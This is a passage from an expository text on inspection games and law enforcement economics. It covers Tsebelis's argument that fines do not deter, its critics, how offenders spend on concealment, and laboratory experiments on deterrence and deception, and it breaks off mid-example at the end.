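In the mixed equilibrium, the inspection rate depends on the rule-breaker's payoffs, including the fine. The violation rate depends on the inspector's payoffs, which do not include the fine.

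Suppose g is 10, k is 2 and r is 8. The table shows what happens when the fine doubles from 50 to 100.

| | F = 50 | F = 100 |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 10% |
| Violation rate | 25% | 25% |
| Encounters with a violation that the inspector catches | 5% | 2.5% |
| Encounters with a violation that escapes | 20% | 22.5% |
| Average fine per violation | 10 | 10 |

If the fine doubled and inspectors kept checking 20 per cent of the time, violators would lose 10 on average and violations would fall. But inspectors would then catch fewer violators, so checks would no longer cover their cost and inspectors would cut back. Once the inspection rate fell to 10 per cent, violators would break even again and the larger fine would no longer provide extra deterrence.

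The rule-breaker earns zero on average at either fine. With no fine, it would earn 10 from every violation, so the fine does reduce its earnings, but once the fine is larger than the gain, raising it further makes no difference. The heavier fine leads to lighter inspection, which lets more violations escape, and this exactly offsets the doubled cost of each violation that inspectors catch.

As in the Deceiver's Game, fines reduce violations when they go to the inspectors. If inspectors kept a tenth of every fine on top of their reward of 8, the violation rate would be about 15 per cent (2/13) at a fine of 50 and 11 per cent at a fine of 100.

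### The Robinson Crusoe fallacy

Tsebelis (1989), in *The Abuse of Probability In Political Analysis*, used the inspection game to attack Gary Becker's economic theory of crime, in which a would-be offender weighs the gain from a crime against the expected punishment. In Becker's theory, a higher fine makes crime less worthwhile, so crime falls. Tsebelis objects that this treats the chance of being caught as independent of what offenders do, like the chance of rain, when the chance of meeting a police patrol depends on how many drivers speed. He calls the mistake the Robinson Crusoe fallacy, after the castaway who behaves as if he were alone on his island until he finds a footprint.

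The same argument applies to rewards for good behaviour. Suppose a welfare programme gives people who obey the law an income of 4. Violating then gains them only 6 more than obeying, so inspectors need to check 12 per cent of the time instead of 20. Law-abiding people are better off, but the violation rate stays at 25 per cent. Tsebelis extends the point to regulated firms, countries under economic sanctions and employees under supervision. An employer might still want heavy penalties, but only to reduce the supervision needed. How often people break the rules changes only if the payoffs of whoever does the monitoring change.

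As evidence, Tsebelis cites Nagin's 1978 review for the US National Academy of Sciences, which found too little evidence to confirm that penalties deter crime. This fits the model but only weakly supports it, since crime statistics could fail to show a deterrent effect for several reasons. One, which Tsebelis mentions, is that legal systems may become stricter when crime rises.

### Inspectors who keep their word

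Tsebelis also argues that it makes no difference who moves first. If the police decided to check more often than the equilibrium rate, everyone would obey the law, and the police would then want to check less. But this assumes that the police can go back on their decision. In a 1992 reply, Hirshleifer and Rasmusen let the police announce a policy and stick to it, and penalties then affect crime again, as Franckx explains in *Penalty and crime with lumpy choices* (2002).

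The size of the fine matters most when the inspection budget is tight. With the numbers above, if the inspector can afford to check only 15 per cent of the time, violating earns 2.5 on average at a fine of 50 but loses 5 at a fine of 100, so only the larger fine deters violations.

However, an inspector who can commit may not want to deter anyone, and a bigger reward for catching violators can then increase violations. Suppose that each violation also costs the inspector 2, whether or not a check uncovers it. This doesn't affect the equilibrium without commitment, because checking can't undo the loss. With commitment and a fine of 50, the inspector has two serious options:

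- Checking slightly more than 20 per cent of the time stops all violations and costs about 0.4.
- Checking slightly less than 20 per cent of the time lets everyone violate. The inspector loses 2 from the violations and makes about 1.2 from catching some of them, a net loss of 0.8.

The inspector therefore chooses to deter. If the reward rises from 8 to 12, the catches bring in about 2, which cancels the loss from the violations. The inspector then does better by keeping inspections just rare enough for people to go on offending. Without commitment, the same increase would have lowered the violation rate from 25 to about 17 per cent, but with commitment it raises the rate from zero to 100 per cent. A fine of 100 would make deterrence the better choice again, because it would halve both the checks needed to deter and the amount brought in by letting people offend.

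Very large fines can also deter violations without commitment if something keeps the chance of exposure from falling too low. Nothing does in the basic game, where inspectors respond to a fine of 1,000 by checking 1 per cent of the time. But if accidents and complaints expose 5 per cent of violations whatever the inspectors do, any fine above 200 makes violating unprofitable on average, even if inspectors stop checking.

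### More than two options

Hirshleifer and Rasmusen also object that the basic game allows only two choices, breaking the rule or obeying it. If offenders can choose how much crime to commit and the police can choose how hard to work, each side can settle on a definite amount instead of randomising. An offender then cuts back until the last bit of crime is just worth the risk, and that point depends on the penalty.

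Franckx looks at what happens between these two cases, when people choose from several levels of compliance, each with its own fine, and the agency can't commit to an inspection rate. In an invented example, a firm can spend 10 on full compliance, 4 on partial compliance or nothing. The fine is 2 for partial compliance and 20 for none. A check costs the agency 2 and is worth 3 to it if the firm has complied partially, and more if the firm hasn't complied at all.

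Even a firm that expects an inspection prefers partial compliance, which costs it 6 in total. The agency gains by checking such firms, so it checks every time, and every firm complies partially and pays the fine. Doubling both fines changes nothing, because partial compliance then costs 8, still less than the 10 for full compliance. But if the fines rise to 7 and 70, partial compliance costs 11 when inspection is certain, so firms no longer always choose it. They comply fully a third of the time and partially otherwise, while the agency checks about 86 per cent of the time. Doubling the fines again halves the inspection rate but doesn't change how often firms comply fully.

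A large enough fine can therefore change which options people choose between, even though small changes to the fine have no effect. Tsebelis had allowed for this in a theorem about games with more options, which says that changing a player's payoffs either leaves that player's mix of options unchanged or changes which options are in it. In Franckx's model, when both sides randomise, no fine is large enough to make people always comply.

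### When a higher penalty increases offending

In the basic game, inspectors respond to a higher fine by reducing inspections just enough to cancel its effect. In some extended versions of the game, a higher fine increases offending.

*Residual Deterrence* (Dilmé and Garrett, 2015) adds a cost of starting and stopping inspections. For instance, a regulator might have to move staff or learn about an unfamiliar market. The regulator faces a new firm in each period, and firms know about past convictions but not about inspections that found nothing.

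After a conviction, firms know that the regulator has just been inspecting. If the regulator were likely to continue, no firm would offend and inspecting would waste money, so in equilibrium the regulator must be willing to stop. Because it will have to pay to start again, stopping is worthwhile only if few firms will offend for a while. Each conviction is therefore followed by a quiet spell, which gives the paper its title.

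Suppose the payoffs are those used above, starting and stopping together cost 5, and the regulator is very patient. Dilmé and Garrett's formulas then give no offences in the first two periods after a conviction and a one-in-three chance of an offence in the next. After that, firms offend two thirds of the time until the next conviction. At a fine of 50, convictions come every 10 periods on average, and half of all firms offend. At a fine of 100, the regulator inspects half as often, convictions come every 17.5 periods, and 57 per cent of firms offend. Offending rises with the larger fine because the quiet spells after convictions are the same length but less frequent.

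This result holds in the long run, but a sudden and large enough increase in the fine can stop offending for a few periods. The result also depends on what the regulator does when it isn't inspecting. Dilmé and Garrett expect that higher fines would improve deterrence if the regulator always had to inspect some industry and could only choose which one, because the total amount of inspection couldn't fall.

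A different mechanism operates when an offence needs two people. Spengler (2012), in *Endogenising Detection in an Asymmetric Penalties Corruption Game*, models a briber, an official and an inspector, and finds that a higher penalty on the briber can lead to more completed bribes. Spengler (2014), in *Detection and Deterrence in the Economics of Corruption*, simplifies the game for an experiment and uses numbers that make the reasoning easier to follow.

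A client can offer an official a bribe of 3 in return for a favour worth 8. If the official accepts and an inspector checks, the official pays a fine of 6 and the client a fine of 8. If the official refuses and an inspector checks, only the client pays, and the fine is 2. Each player's choices have to keep another player indifferent:

- The official gains 3 by accepting and risks a fine of 6, so is indifferent when the inspector checks half the time.
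- At that inspection rate, the client gains 1 on average from an accepted offer and loses 1 from a refused one. The client is indifferent when the official accepts half the time.
- A check improves the inspector's payoff by 21 if there is a completed bribe, breaks even if the official has refused an offer, and loses 2 if there was no offer. The inspector is indifferent when the client makes an offer 16 per cent of the time, so that 8 per cent of encounters end in a completed bribe.

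Raising the client's fine for a completed bribe from 8 to 9 leaves inspections at 50 per cent, because that rate depends only on the official's payoffs. An accepted offer now earns the client just 0.5, so the official has to accept two thirds of the time to keep the client indifferent. Offers fall to 12.5 per cent, but completed bribes rise slightly, to 8.3 per cent, because fewer offers mean more wasted checks and the inspector needs more completed bribes to make up for them.

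A higher fine for the official has the opposite effect. If it rises from 6 to 10, the inspection rate falls to 30 per cent and bribery becomes safer for the client. To keep the client indifferent, the official now accepts only 19 per cent of offers. The client offers bribes 34 per cent of the time instead of 16, but completed bribes fall to 6.3 per cent.

These results hold only when all three players randomise. If the official always delivers the favour, the game reduces to the one Tsebelis studied, and penalties on the briber affect only inspections. The model still gives a reason to be careful with advice from models that fix the chance of detection in advance, such as the one by Lambsdorff and Nell that Spengler discusses. That model recommends severe penalties both for offering bribes and for returning the favour.

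Inspectors may also cut back because their employer can't see how hard they work. In *Black Sheep or Scapegoats?*, an authority hires an agent to monitor people and sees only how many offenders the agent catches. A low count could mean the agent watches closely and few people dare to offend, or that the agent hardly watches at all. When different amounts of monitoring would produce the same count, the authority can get the agent to do only the smallest amount. A higher expected punishment lowers the maximum amount of monitoring the authority can get, so deterrence can fall.

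### Finite populations and the speed of copying

Ishikawa and Fontanari argue that large fines do suppress crime once chance is taken into account. Their model has separate populations of citizens and inspectors, who copy more successful peers in the same role. In very large populations, violations and inspections rise and fall in cycles, much as the strategies do in the Deceiver's Game. The average violation rate in these populations is still k/r, regardless of the fine.

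A large fine makes crime peak higher and then fall closer to zero. In a finite population, the last few violators can then disappear by chance, which ends crime permanently because no violators remain for others to copy.

Ishikawa and Fontanari simulated 1,000 citizens and 100 inspectors, starting with half of the citizens breaking the rule and half of the inspectors checking. Crime almost always died out when fines were very large and, more surprisingly, when they were only slightly above the gain from crime. When the fine is that small, inspectors have to check nearly all the time to hold violations back, so the cycle runs close to the point where every inspector checks. If chance removes the last inspector who doesn't check, inspections stay at 100 per cent and crime slowly dies out. Moderate fines carried the highest risk that everyone would end up breaking the rule.

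Chance only partly explains why large fines work in this model. Agents are more likely to copy a peer who is further ahead. A larger fine widens the gap between a law-abiding citizen and a rule-breaker who has just paid it, but doesn't change the gaps between inspectors. Citizens therefore give up crime quickly, while inspectors are slow to cut back on inspections. In the basic game, the fine has no lasting effect on crime because inspectors cut back in response to it.

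The size of the fine would make no difference if agents were equally likely to copy anyone who did better than them, however large the gap. Whether the fine is 50 or 5,000, a rule-breaker who pays it does worse than a law-abiding citizen, and one who escapes it does better. The result therefore depends on people reacting more strongly to larger losses, which seems plausible, and on inspectors not adapting faster in the same way. Crime also ends permanently only if nobody tries it again once it has stopped.

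The advantage of large fines disappears when inspectors are very scarce relative to citizens. The inspectors' mix of strategies then changes much faster than the citizens', so the outcome depends on the initial violation rate. If that rate is above k/r, checking is profitable, all the inspectors soon check, and crime dies out. If it is below k/r, checking loses money, the inspectors all stop, and eventually every citizen breaks the rule. With k/r at 25 per cent, a society that starts with 10 per cent of citizens breaking the rule would probably end up with more crime than one that starts with 50 per cent.

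### What people do in the laboratory

Laboratory experiments can test the paradox directly because the experimenter sets the payoffs. Rauhut and Junker (2009), in *Punishment Deters Crime Because Humans Are Bounded in Their Strategic Decision-Making*, report on 196 participants at the University of Leipzig. After the participants earned money in a quiz, the computer made half of them inspectors and half potential thieves for all 30 rounds.

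In each round, the computer randomly grouped two potential thieves with two inspectors. Each potential thief had their own inspector and could steal from the other potential thief, gaining 5 points while the victim lost 10. An inspector paid 5 points to check and earned 10 if the check uncovered a theft. The fine was 6 points for 15 rounds and 25 points for the other 15. Some sessions started with the low fine and others with the high fine.

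In equilibrium, the higher fine should lower the inspection rate from 83 to 20 per cent and leave the theft rate at 50 per cent. Inspections fell, but by less than predicted, and theft fell too. The fine affected theft more strongly than inspections, and Rauhut and Junker's estimate implies that it cut the odds that a given participant would steal by about two thirds.

The two departures from the prediction are consistent with each other. In the earlier example, doubling the fine to 100 should halve the inspection rate to 10 per cent. If inspectors only cut back to 15 per cent, violating loses 5 on average, so people have good reason to violate less. In the experiment, theft was below the prediction at the high fine, when there was more inspection than predicted, and above it at the low fine, when there was less.

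Rauhut and Junker compared the results with simulated players who make random errors, either in learning about others or in making decisions. They conclude that people make both kinds of error, and that punishment works because of these limits on rationality. In a companion article with the same number of participants, *Higher Punishment, Less Control?* (2009), Rauhut finds that people learn slowly in this game. Fifteen rounds at each fine may therefore have been too few for inspectors to adjust fully. If so, some of the fall in theft would have faded with more rounds.

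Other experiments have had similar results. Dilmé and Garrett, citing Nosenzo and colleagues, note that players in laboratory inspection games typically respond to their own payoffs, although in equilibrium only their opponent's payoffs should matter.

Spengler tested the bribery game in a pilot with 18 participants, who used sliders to set the probability of each action. The table compares the predicted share of completed bribes with the average in each session.

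| | Prediction | Session 1 | Session 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original fines | 8.0% | 18% | 12% |
| Official's fine raised from 6 to 10 | 6.3% | 8% | 3% |
| Client's fine raised from 8 to 9 | 8.3% | 11% | 6% |

Raising the official's fine reduced completed bribes, as predicted. Raising the client's fine also reduced them, although the prediction was an increase of only 0.3 percentage points, far too small to detect with 18 participants. Spengler also couldn't separate the effect of the fines from that of the order in which participants faced them. The game has another equilibrium in which nobody offers a bribe, and some participants moved towards it, so part of the fall may have come from experience with the game. The changes were closer to the predictions in the first session, where participants had paper for notes and took much longer over their decisions, than in the second.

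## Spending on concealment as a response to the penalty

Offenders can respond to a fine by breaking the rule less often, but they can also shred documents, hold their meetings abroad or buy equipment that leaves no trace. Sanchirico (2006), in *Detection Avoidance*, complains that theories of law enforcement have largely ignored such concealment. In Sanchirico's example, a longer sentence for securities fraud deters some fraud but also leads the remaining fraudsters to hide theirs more carefully.

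### Becker's case for high fines

Becker's 1968 theory of crime, which Tsebelis attacked, also contains an argument for very high fines. A fine of 100 with a 10 per cent chance of detection deters a risk-neutral offender, who cares only about averages, as well as a fine of 1,000 with a 1 per cent chance. Checks use up staff and money, whereas a fine only transfers money from the offender to the state. A regulator can therefore keep people compliant at lower cost by raising the fine and checking less, as Dechenaux and Samuel (2016) summarise the argument in *Optimal Fines under Announced and Surprise Inspections*. On this argument, the best fine is the largest one the offender can pay.

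*Black Sheep or Scapegoats?* points out that the argument relies on the government being able to set the fine and the detection probability independently. Hiding is a problem for the argument even if inspectors, unlike those in Tsebelis's game, never change how often they check.

### What hiding is worth

A higher fine makes concealment worth more, as the deceiver's payoff formula showed. To see how much more an offender will spend on it, suppose that one who keeps the gain when caught and spends h on hiding faces a detection probability of

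d = 0.5 · e^(−h/10).

An offender who spends nothing on hiding has a 50 per cent chance of being fined, and every 7 units spent roughly halve that chance. Each extra unit lowers the expected fine by about a tenth of its current size, so the offender keeps spending until the expected fine is down to 10. If the fine is 20 or less, the expected fine starts at 10 or less and hiding isn't worthwhile.

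| Fine | Spending on hiding | Detection probability | Expected fine | Total burden | Burden if hiding were impossible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 50% | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| 40 | 7 | 25% | 10 | 17 | 20 |
| 100 | 16 | 10% | 10 | 26 | 50 |
| 200 | 23 | 5% | 10 | 33 | 100 |

Raising the fine from 40 to 200 would multiply the offender's burden by five if concealment were impossible, but when it is possible the burden only doubles. The whole increase is spent on concealment, because the state collects an average of 10 per offence whatever the fine.

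The offender's burden still rises with the fine, whatever the particular curve. For any given amount of hiding, a higher fine costs the offender at least as much as a lower one, so the offender's cheapest option cannot get cheaper. If people choose only whether to offend, and pay for hiding only if they do, concealment weakens deterrence and wastes resources but does not reverse the effect of the fine.

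### When inspectors respond to hiding

Inspectors who can't commit to a rate of checking also respond to hiding. In the inspection game with a gain of 10, a fine of 50, an inspection cost of 2 and a reward of 8 for each catch, inspectors check 20 per cent of the time and 25 per cent of people break the rule. These rates hold if every check on a violator succeeds. *Inspection and crime prevention* (2013) describes a more general game in which a check catches a violator only with some probability. Suppose a violator can halve this probability by spending 2.

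At the old inspection rate, hiding saves the violator 5 in expected fines and costs 2, so violators hide. Violating then stays profitable until the inspection rate reaches 32 per cent. Inspectors now catch only half of the violators they check, so a check pays for itself only if violations are twice as common as before.

| | Hiding impossible | Hiding possible |
|---|---|---|
| Inspection rate | 20% | 32% |
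| Violation rate | 25% | 50% |
| Encounters with a violation that the inspector catches | 5% | 8% |
| Encounters with a violation that escapes | 20% | 42% |
| Average spending on checks and hiding | 0.4 | 1.64 |

More inspections and arrests therefore coincide with twice as many violations. Violators gain nothing from being able to hide, since they break even on average in both columns, but those harmed by the violations are worse off.

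As in the basic game, doubling the fine halves inspections, here to 16 per cent, and leaves violations unchanged. It doesn't increase the incentive to hide either, because hiding saves a share of the expected fine, and the expected fine stays the same. A higher fine leads to more concealment only if something stops inspectors from cutting back this far. One possibility appears in *Data-Driven Monitoring and Deterrence in a Changing Environment* (2024), where a monitor who also checks to learn about offenders keeps checking more than the immediate payoff justifies.

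### Trading checks for fines

Most economists who study concealment assume, like Becker, that a regulator sets its policy in advance and keeps to it. Malik (1990) showed in *Avoidance, Screening and Optimum Enforcement* that, under this assumption, the best fine may be below the maximum. Becker treated a fine as a transfer that costs society nothing, but people use up real resources trying to avoid it through concealment.

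How much this matters depends on when offenders hide. Suppose a factory that breaks a rule conceals the evidence only after hearing that an inspector is coming, and the detection curve above applies. If the regulator inspects every factory and the fine is 40, each offending factory spends 7 on hiding and bears a total burden of 17.

Now suppose the regulator raises the fine to 200 so that it can inspect fewer factories. To keep the average burden at 17, it has to inspect about 51 per cent of them, not the 20 per cent that would deter just as well on Becker's reasoning, because a factory that expects an inspector now spends 23 on hiding and bears a burden of 33. Average spending on hiding rises from 7 to 12 per offending factory, so the change saves society money only if an inspection costs more than 10.

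Surprise inspections remove this problem. A factory that gets no warning must decide how much to hide before it knows whether anyone will come, so its spending on hiding depends on the fine multiplied by the chance of an inspection. It spends 7 whether an inspection is certain and the fine is 40, or the chance of an inspection is one in five and the fine is 200. In Dechenaux and Samuel's model, too, the maximal fine is always best when inspections are a surprise, but not always when the regulator announces them.

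*Visible or Covert?* (2026), a study of ticket inspections, explains that uniformed inspectors remind passengers of the risk but also let fare dodgers see and avoid them. Inspectors in plain clothes may catch more offenders but deter fewer.

A regulator that failed to account for concealment could catch fewer offenders even as more factories offended. Suppose it announced its inspections, set the fine at 200 and, following Becker's reasoning, cut the inspection rate to 20 per cent. The average burden of offending would fall from 17 to less than 7. If the gains from offending were spread evenly between 0 and 50, the share of factories that offend would rise from 66 to 87 per cent, while the share caught would fall from 17 to less than 1 per cent.

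Langlais (2008), in *Detection Avoidance and Deterrence*, finds that the same combination can occur when the authorities do take hiding into account. In Langlais's model, public spending on detection makes offenders' efforts to hide more effective at the margin, so cutting that spending discourages hiding. If hiding responds more to the frequency of punishment than to its severity, the maximal fine is always best for society, as Becker thought. Harsher policies then lead to fewer arrests and possibly more crimes. Langlais doesn't treat the extra crimes as necessarily bad, because the model allows for too much deterrence as well as too little.

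Offenders can also hide the money instead of the crime. *Too much or not enough crimes?* (Langlais, 2007) models criminals who spend money to protect their gains from seizure in case the police catch them. The best fine in this model is always the maximum, unlike in Malik's, but raising that maximum can either increase or decrease the number of crimes.

### Firms that choose how easy they are to inspect

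The rule that hiding never reverses deterrence rests on the assumption that people hide only if they offend. Heyes (1994), in *Environmental Enforcement When 'Inspectability' Is Endogenous*, looks at firms that pay for concealment before they know whether they will have anything to conceal. In the model, discharges are accidental, and a firm chooses how much care to take to prevent them and how difficult its plant will be to inspect. Heyes's examples of making a plant harder to inspect include clean dummy areas for inspectors to sample and extra land that puts a pollution source further from the remote sensors at the fence.

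An invented example shows how a higher fine can lead to more pollution. A careless firm has a 40 per cent chance of a discharge. Taking care costs 6 and lowers the chance to 10 per cent. Inspectors discover half of all discharges at an open plant. At an opaque plant, which costs 7 more, they discover only 10 per cent. The table gives the firm's average total cost.

| | Fine of 30 | Fine of 50 | Fine of 150 | Fine of 300 |
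|---|---|---|---|---|
| Careless, open plant | **6** | 10 | 30 | 60 |
| Careful, open plant | 7.5 | **8.5** | 13.5 | 21 |
| Careless, opaque plant | 8.2 | 9 | **13** | 19 |
| Careful, opaque plant | 13.3 | 13.5 | 14.5 | **16** |

At a fine of 50, the firm takes care and keeps an open plant. At 150, it builds an opaque plant and stops taking care, so discharges become four times as common. The incentive to take care depends on the expected fine per discharge, which is 25 at the open plant with a fine of 50 but only 15 at the opaque plant with a fine of 150. At 300, the expected fine per discharge rises to 30 and the firm takes care again, while still paying for the opaque plant.

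A higher fine always raises the firm's own costs, and it can also leave everyone downstream of the firm worse off.

Heyes gives an exact condition for a higher fine to reduce care when firms can vary care and hiding by small amounts. Care falls if each extra unit of hiding removes a growing proportion of the remaining detection probability, and rises if that proportion shrinks. With the exponential curve used earlier, the proportion is constant, so a higher fine leaves care unchanged. Heyes sees no particular reason to expect the proportion to grow rather than shrink in real inspections.

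Plants also take years to replace, so a reform can look successful at first. Suppose the fine rises from 30 to 150. The firm still has its open plant, so it starts taking care, which cuts the chance of a discharge from 40 to 10 per cent. When the plant wears out, the firm builds an opaque one and stops taking care, and the chance returns to 40 per cent. Heyes calls this pattern regulatory fade and offers it as an alternative to the theory of regulatory capture, in which reforms wear off because inspectors come to side with the firms they inspect.

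More frequent inspections have the same effects as higher fines in this model, but more thorough inspections do not. If greater thoroughness raised detection from 10 to 30 per cent at the opaque plant and from 50 to 60 per cent at the open one, a firm facing a fine of 150 would go back to an open plant and take care. Heyes therefore recommends fewer, more thorough inspections where firms can largely control how easy they are to inspect. This advice assumes that thoroughness makes extra concealment less effective. A method that raised detection only at open plants would encourage concealment.

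### Cartels with a way to confess

Companies that fix prices also go to some trouble to hide it. Jensen, Kvaløy and colleagues (2013), in *Crime and punishment*, mention encrypted messages, unregistered mobile phones and meetings in Switzerland. In their model of a cartel, a higher fine can do harm for a different reason, which involves leniency programmes that reduce a company's fine if it confesses.

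A cartel member stays silent only if silence is worth more to it than confessing. A higher fine makes staying in the cartel less valuable, so the cartel has to spend more on concealment to keep its members from confessing. The extra spending lowers the chance of detection, which makes it worthwhile to charge customers more.

Suppose that detected cartels lose their illegal profits and also pay a fine, and that each extra unit of profit raises the fine by an amount equal to the current level of profits. With a 20 per cent chance of detection, the cartel keeps an extra unit of profit 80 per cent of the time and pays the extra fine 20 per cent of the time, so it stops raising its price when profits reach 4. If more concealment cuts the chance of detection to 10 per cent, the cartel keeps raising its price until profits reach 9.

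Without a leniency programme, a higher fine always lowers the cartel's price. Members are more tempted to secretly undercut the others and take their customers when the agreed price is high, so a cartel weakened by a fine must lower its price to prevent undercutting. A leniency programme lets the other members respond to undercutting by confessing. Once everyone expects this, the undercutter confesses too and loses the illegal profit. The temptation to undercut then no longer grows with the price, so the cartel doesn't need to keep its price down to prevent it.

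The result holds only if the chance to confess is what limits the cartel, and harm is less likely if detected companies keep their illegal profits. Increasing every fine by a flat amount can raise prices, whereas making fines climb more steeply with the overcharge lowers them. Jensen and colleagues worry that competition authorities have mostly made flat increases. US guidelines, for example, start from 20 per cent of the affected sales, whatever the overcharge.

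A higher fine leaves the cartel worse off even when its customers pay more, because the cartel has to spend more on concealment to keep its members in the agreement.

### An arms race

In *Dynamic monitoring of adaptive fraud* (Baha, 2022), both sides can keep investing. An attacker, such as a data thief, can pay for a new hiding technique that makes its attacks undetectable until the defender pays for a new detection method. The defender doesn't see the attacker invest, but when it has caught nothing for a while, it becomes less confident that its methods still work.

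In Baha's cybersecurity example, an attack of size a earns the attacker 2√a. If the defender can detect it, the attacker also expects to lose a times the monitoring rate times the penalty. When the rate times the penalty equals 2, the attacker's best detectable attack has size 0.25 and earns 0.5 after the expected loss. Doubling the penalty shrinks that attack to about 0.06 and its net earnings to 0.25. If the largest possible attack has size 1, an undetectable attacker earns 2 in both cases. The higher penalty therefore cuts the size of detectable attacks by three quarters but raises the benefit of becoming undetectable from 1.5 to 1.75.

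If hiding was not quite worth its cost before, that increase can start an arms race. The average attack in this example would then grow if attacks were undetectable more than a fifth of the time. Baha proves that penalties above a certain level can increase the average attack, and that the defender may do better with a milder policy under which neither side invests.

In this model, unlike in Becker's theory, monitoring and penalties are not interchangeable. Doubling the monitoring rate and halving the penalty leaves the attacker's earnings the same, but the defender catches detectable attacks twice as often. A period without catches is then a clearer sign that the defender's detection methods are out of date, so the defender updates them sooner and the attacker invests less in hiding.

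### Making concealment less attractive

One remedy is to reduce the penalty for offenders who confess. Kaplow and Shavell (1994), in *Optimal Law Enforcement with Self-Reporting of Behavior*, point out that the authorities don't have to look for people who report themselves, and that paying a known amount spares offenders the risk of paying a larger one. Innes (2001), in *Violator Avoidance Activities and Self-Reporting in Optimal Law Enforcement*, adds that people who confess have no reason to spend money on hiding.

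In the exponential example, an offender facing a fine of 100 spends 16 on hiding and expects to pay 10 in fines, so it would rather confess and pay any amount below 26. Charging just under 26 for a confession deters offences about as well as the fine alone, but the state receives the whole amount and nobody wastes 16 on concealment. A much lower charge would make offending cheaper. The offer also works only while the threat of detection remains, since otherwise nobody would confess. It is riskier with groups, because members can use the option to confess to discipline one another, as in the cartel model.

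Another remedy is to punish concealment itself. After the collapse of Enron, the US Congress broadened the definition of obstruction of justice, and in 2003 the US Sentencing Commission effectively doubled the sentence for serious cases. Sanchirico argues that such penalties encourage offenders to conceal less, but also to take more care to cover up the concealment they do engage in.

An extra penalty for hiding an offence can reduce violations, but it can fail if violators can also hide the concealment. In the inspection game where violators can spend 2 to halve the chance that a check succeeds, suppose that those caught after hiding their offence pay an extra 40. At the original inspection rate of 20 per cent, hiding saves 5 but costs 6 on average, so violators stop hiding and violations fall from 50 per cent back to 25. But if they can spend one more unit to cover up the traces of hiding,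 they pay 3 in total to save 5, and violations return to 50 per cent.

Sanchirico would prefer to change how investigators gather evidence, so that the same effort at hiding achieves less. His proposals exploit people's mental limits and how easily conspiracies fall apart. Questioning suspects separately is a familiar example, because a false story is hard to keep consistent and each suspect has to trust the others to stick to it.

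### Experiments on punished lies

Several laboratory experiments have tested whether penalties reduce deceptive advice. In *Would I lie to you?*, Cardak, Neelim and colleagues (2017) paired 160 participants at Monash University as advisers and clients. The adviser learned whether a situation was good or bad and reported it to the client, who decided whether to follow the advice. An adviser who reported a bad situation as good was paid well if the client believed it. In some rounds, the computer could fine an adviser whose lie succeeded.

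In equilibrium, fines should leave the rate of lying at 44 per cent and only make clients more trusting, for the same reason that the violation rate in the inspection game does not depend on the fine. The table shows the actual results.

| Fine | Chance of enforcement | Advisers who lied about a bad situation | Clients who followed a good report |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 59% | 49% |
| 5 | 100% | 50% | 56% |
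| 50 | 10% | 29% | 69% |
| 50 | 50% | 24% | 71% |

The large fine roughly halved lying, and it made little difference whether the computer enforced it 50 per cent or 10 per cent of the time. The small, certain fine had no significant effect, although it had the same expected value as the large fine enforced 10 per cent of the time.

Clients' trust made lying more profitable under one of these fines. The payoffs in the experiment imply that, without a fine, an adviser who lied about a bad situation earned 14.5 points more on average than an honest one. With the fine of 50 and 10 per cent enforcement, the advantage rose to about 21 points, because the extra trust was worth 10 points to a liar and the expected fine was about 3.5. This penalty therefore left liars better off than no penalty would have, even without any concealment. At 50 per cent enforcement, the advantage fell to about 8 points.

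Most advisers didn't take the opportunity. They underestimated how much clients would trust them, and they received no feedback between rounds to correct this. With more experience, they might have discovered how well lying paid. Cardak and colleagues also ran sessions that lowered the payoff from lying by the same amounts without calling it a penalty. Comparing the two, they attribute up to two thirds of the large fine's effect to the sense that it marks lying as wrong.

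In *Punishment and disclosure probabilities in an experimental deception game*, Behnk, Barreda-Tarrazona and García-Gallego (2017) let the victims decide whether to punish. A sender who knew the payoffs recommended one of three options to a receiver who didn't. A receiver who accepted a false recommendation and later learned the truth could cut the sender's earnings to 2 euros at no cost. Receivers learned the truth every time in one group and half the time in another.

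Between 78 and 88 per cent of senders were honest when lying could gain them only 1 euro, with no significant difference between the two groups. When lying could gain them 10 euros, honesty in the group with 50 per cent disclosure fell to 66 per cent. Money alone would not explain even that much honesty. If the receiver accepted the recommendation and punished every disclosed lie, a liar in this group would still average 8.50 euros, compared with 5 for an honest sender. Behnk and colleagues suggest that senders dislike the punishment itself, apart from the money they lose.

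Receivers accepted 70 and 78 per cent of recommendations in the two groups with punishment, compared with 33 and 48 per cent in earlier sessions without it. The punishment groups had only 30 and 32 senders, so the experiment could have missed a moderate effect of the disclosure rate.

Both experiments test deterrence, but liars in them could not lower their chance of exposure. Bayer and Sutter (2004) allowed this in *The excess burden of tax evasion*, which paired 240 participants as taxpayers and tax authorities for 20 rounds. Taxpayers who hid their income could buy up to 10 units of concealment, and the authority could buy up to 10 units of detection. The chance of exposure was the authority's share of all units bought, so a taxpayer who bought 6 units against the authority's 4 had a 40 per cent chance of being caught.

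| Tax rate | Surcharge on evaded tax | Predicted concealment | Actual concealment | Taxpayers who evaded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 25% | 3 | 6.9 | 54% |
| 25% | 100% | 5 | 7.2 | 49% |
| 40% | 25% | 5 | 8.0 | 68% |
| 40% | 100% | 8 | 8.0 | 63% |

The tax rate affected both hiding and evasion. The higher surcharge had no significant effect on either, though it should have led to much more hiding. This result counts against the idea that people adjust their concealment finely to the penalty, but the 10-unit limit on hiding weakens the test. At the higher tax rate, about half of evaders' choices were already at the limit under the low surcharge, so a larger penalty could not have raised them.

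## How passing an investigation can make a deceiver more credible

When an auditor approves a company's accounts, lenders become more willing to lend to the company, even if it hid a fraud too well for the auditor to find. A check that fails to expose a deceiver therefore gives other people a reason to believe it.

### Trust after a passed check

Bayes' rule, the formula for updating a probability in the light of evidence, gives the size of this effect. Suppose 30 per cent of the people who claim to be reliable business partners are deceivers, so trust in a claimant starts at 70 per cent. A check catches 60 per cent of deceivers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of honest claimants. Out of 1,000 claimants, 665 honest ones and 120 deceivers pass, so the probability that a claimant who has passed is honest is

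665 / (665 + 120) ≈ 85 per cent.

If the check catches 90 per cent of deceivers, only 30 of them pass, and trust after a pass rises to 665/695, or about 96 per cent. A pass multiplies the odds that a claimant is honest by the pass rate of honest claimants divided by the pass rate of deceivers, a ratio of about 2.4 for the weak check and 9.5 for the strong one. The multiplier is the same for everyone who passes, because observers can't tell how hard a particular claimant was to catch.

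Now suppose that partners deal only with claimants they trust more than 90 per cent, and that one deceiver is so well hidden that any check catches it just one time in ten. A deal is worth 10 to this deceiver and the fine is 20. Without a check, nobody deals with it and it earns nothing. The weak check leaves trust at 85 per cent, so there are still no deals and the deceiver does best to stay away. With the strong check, it expects

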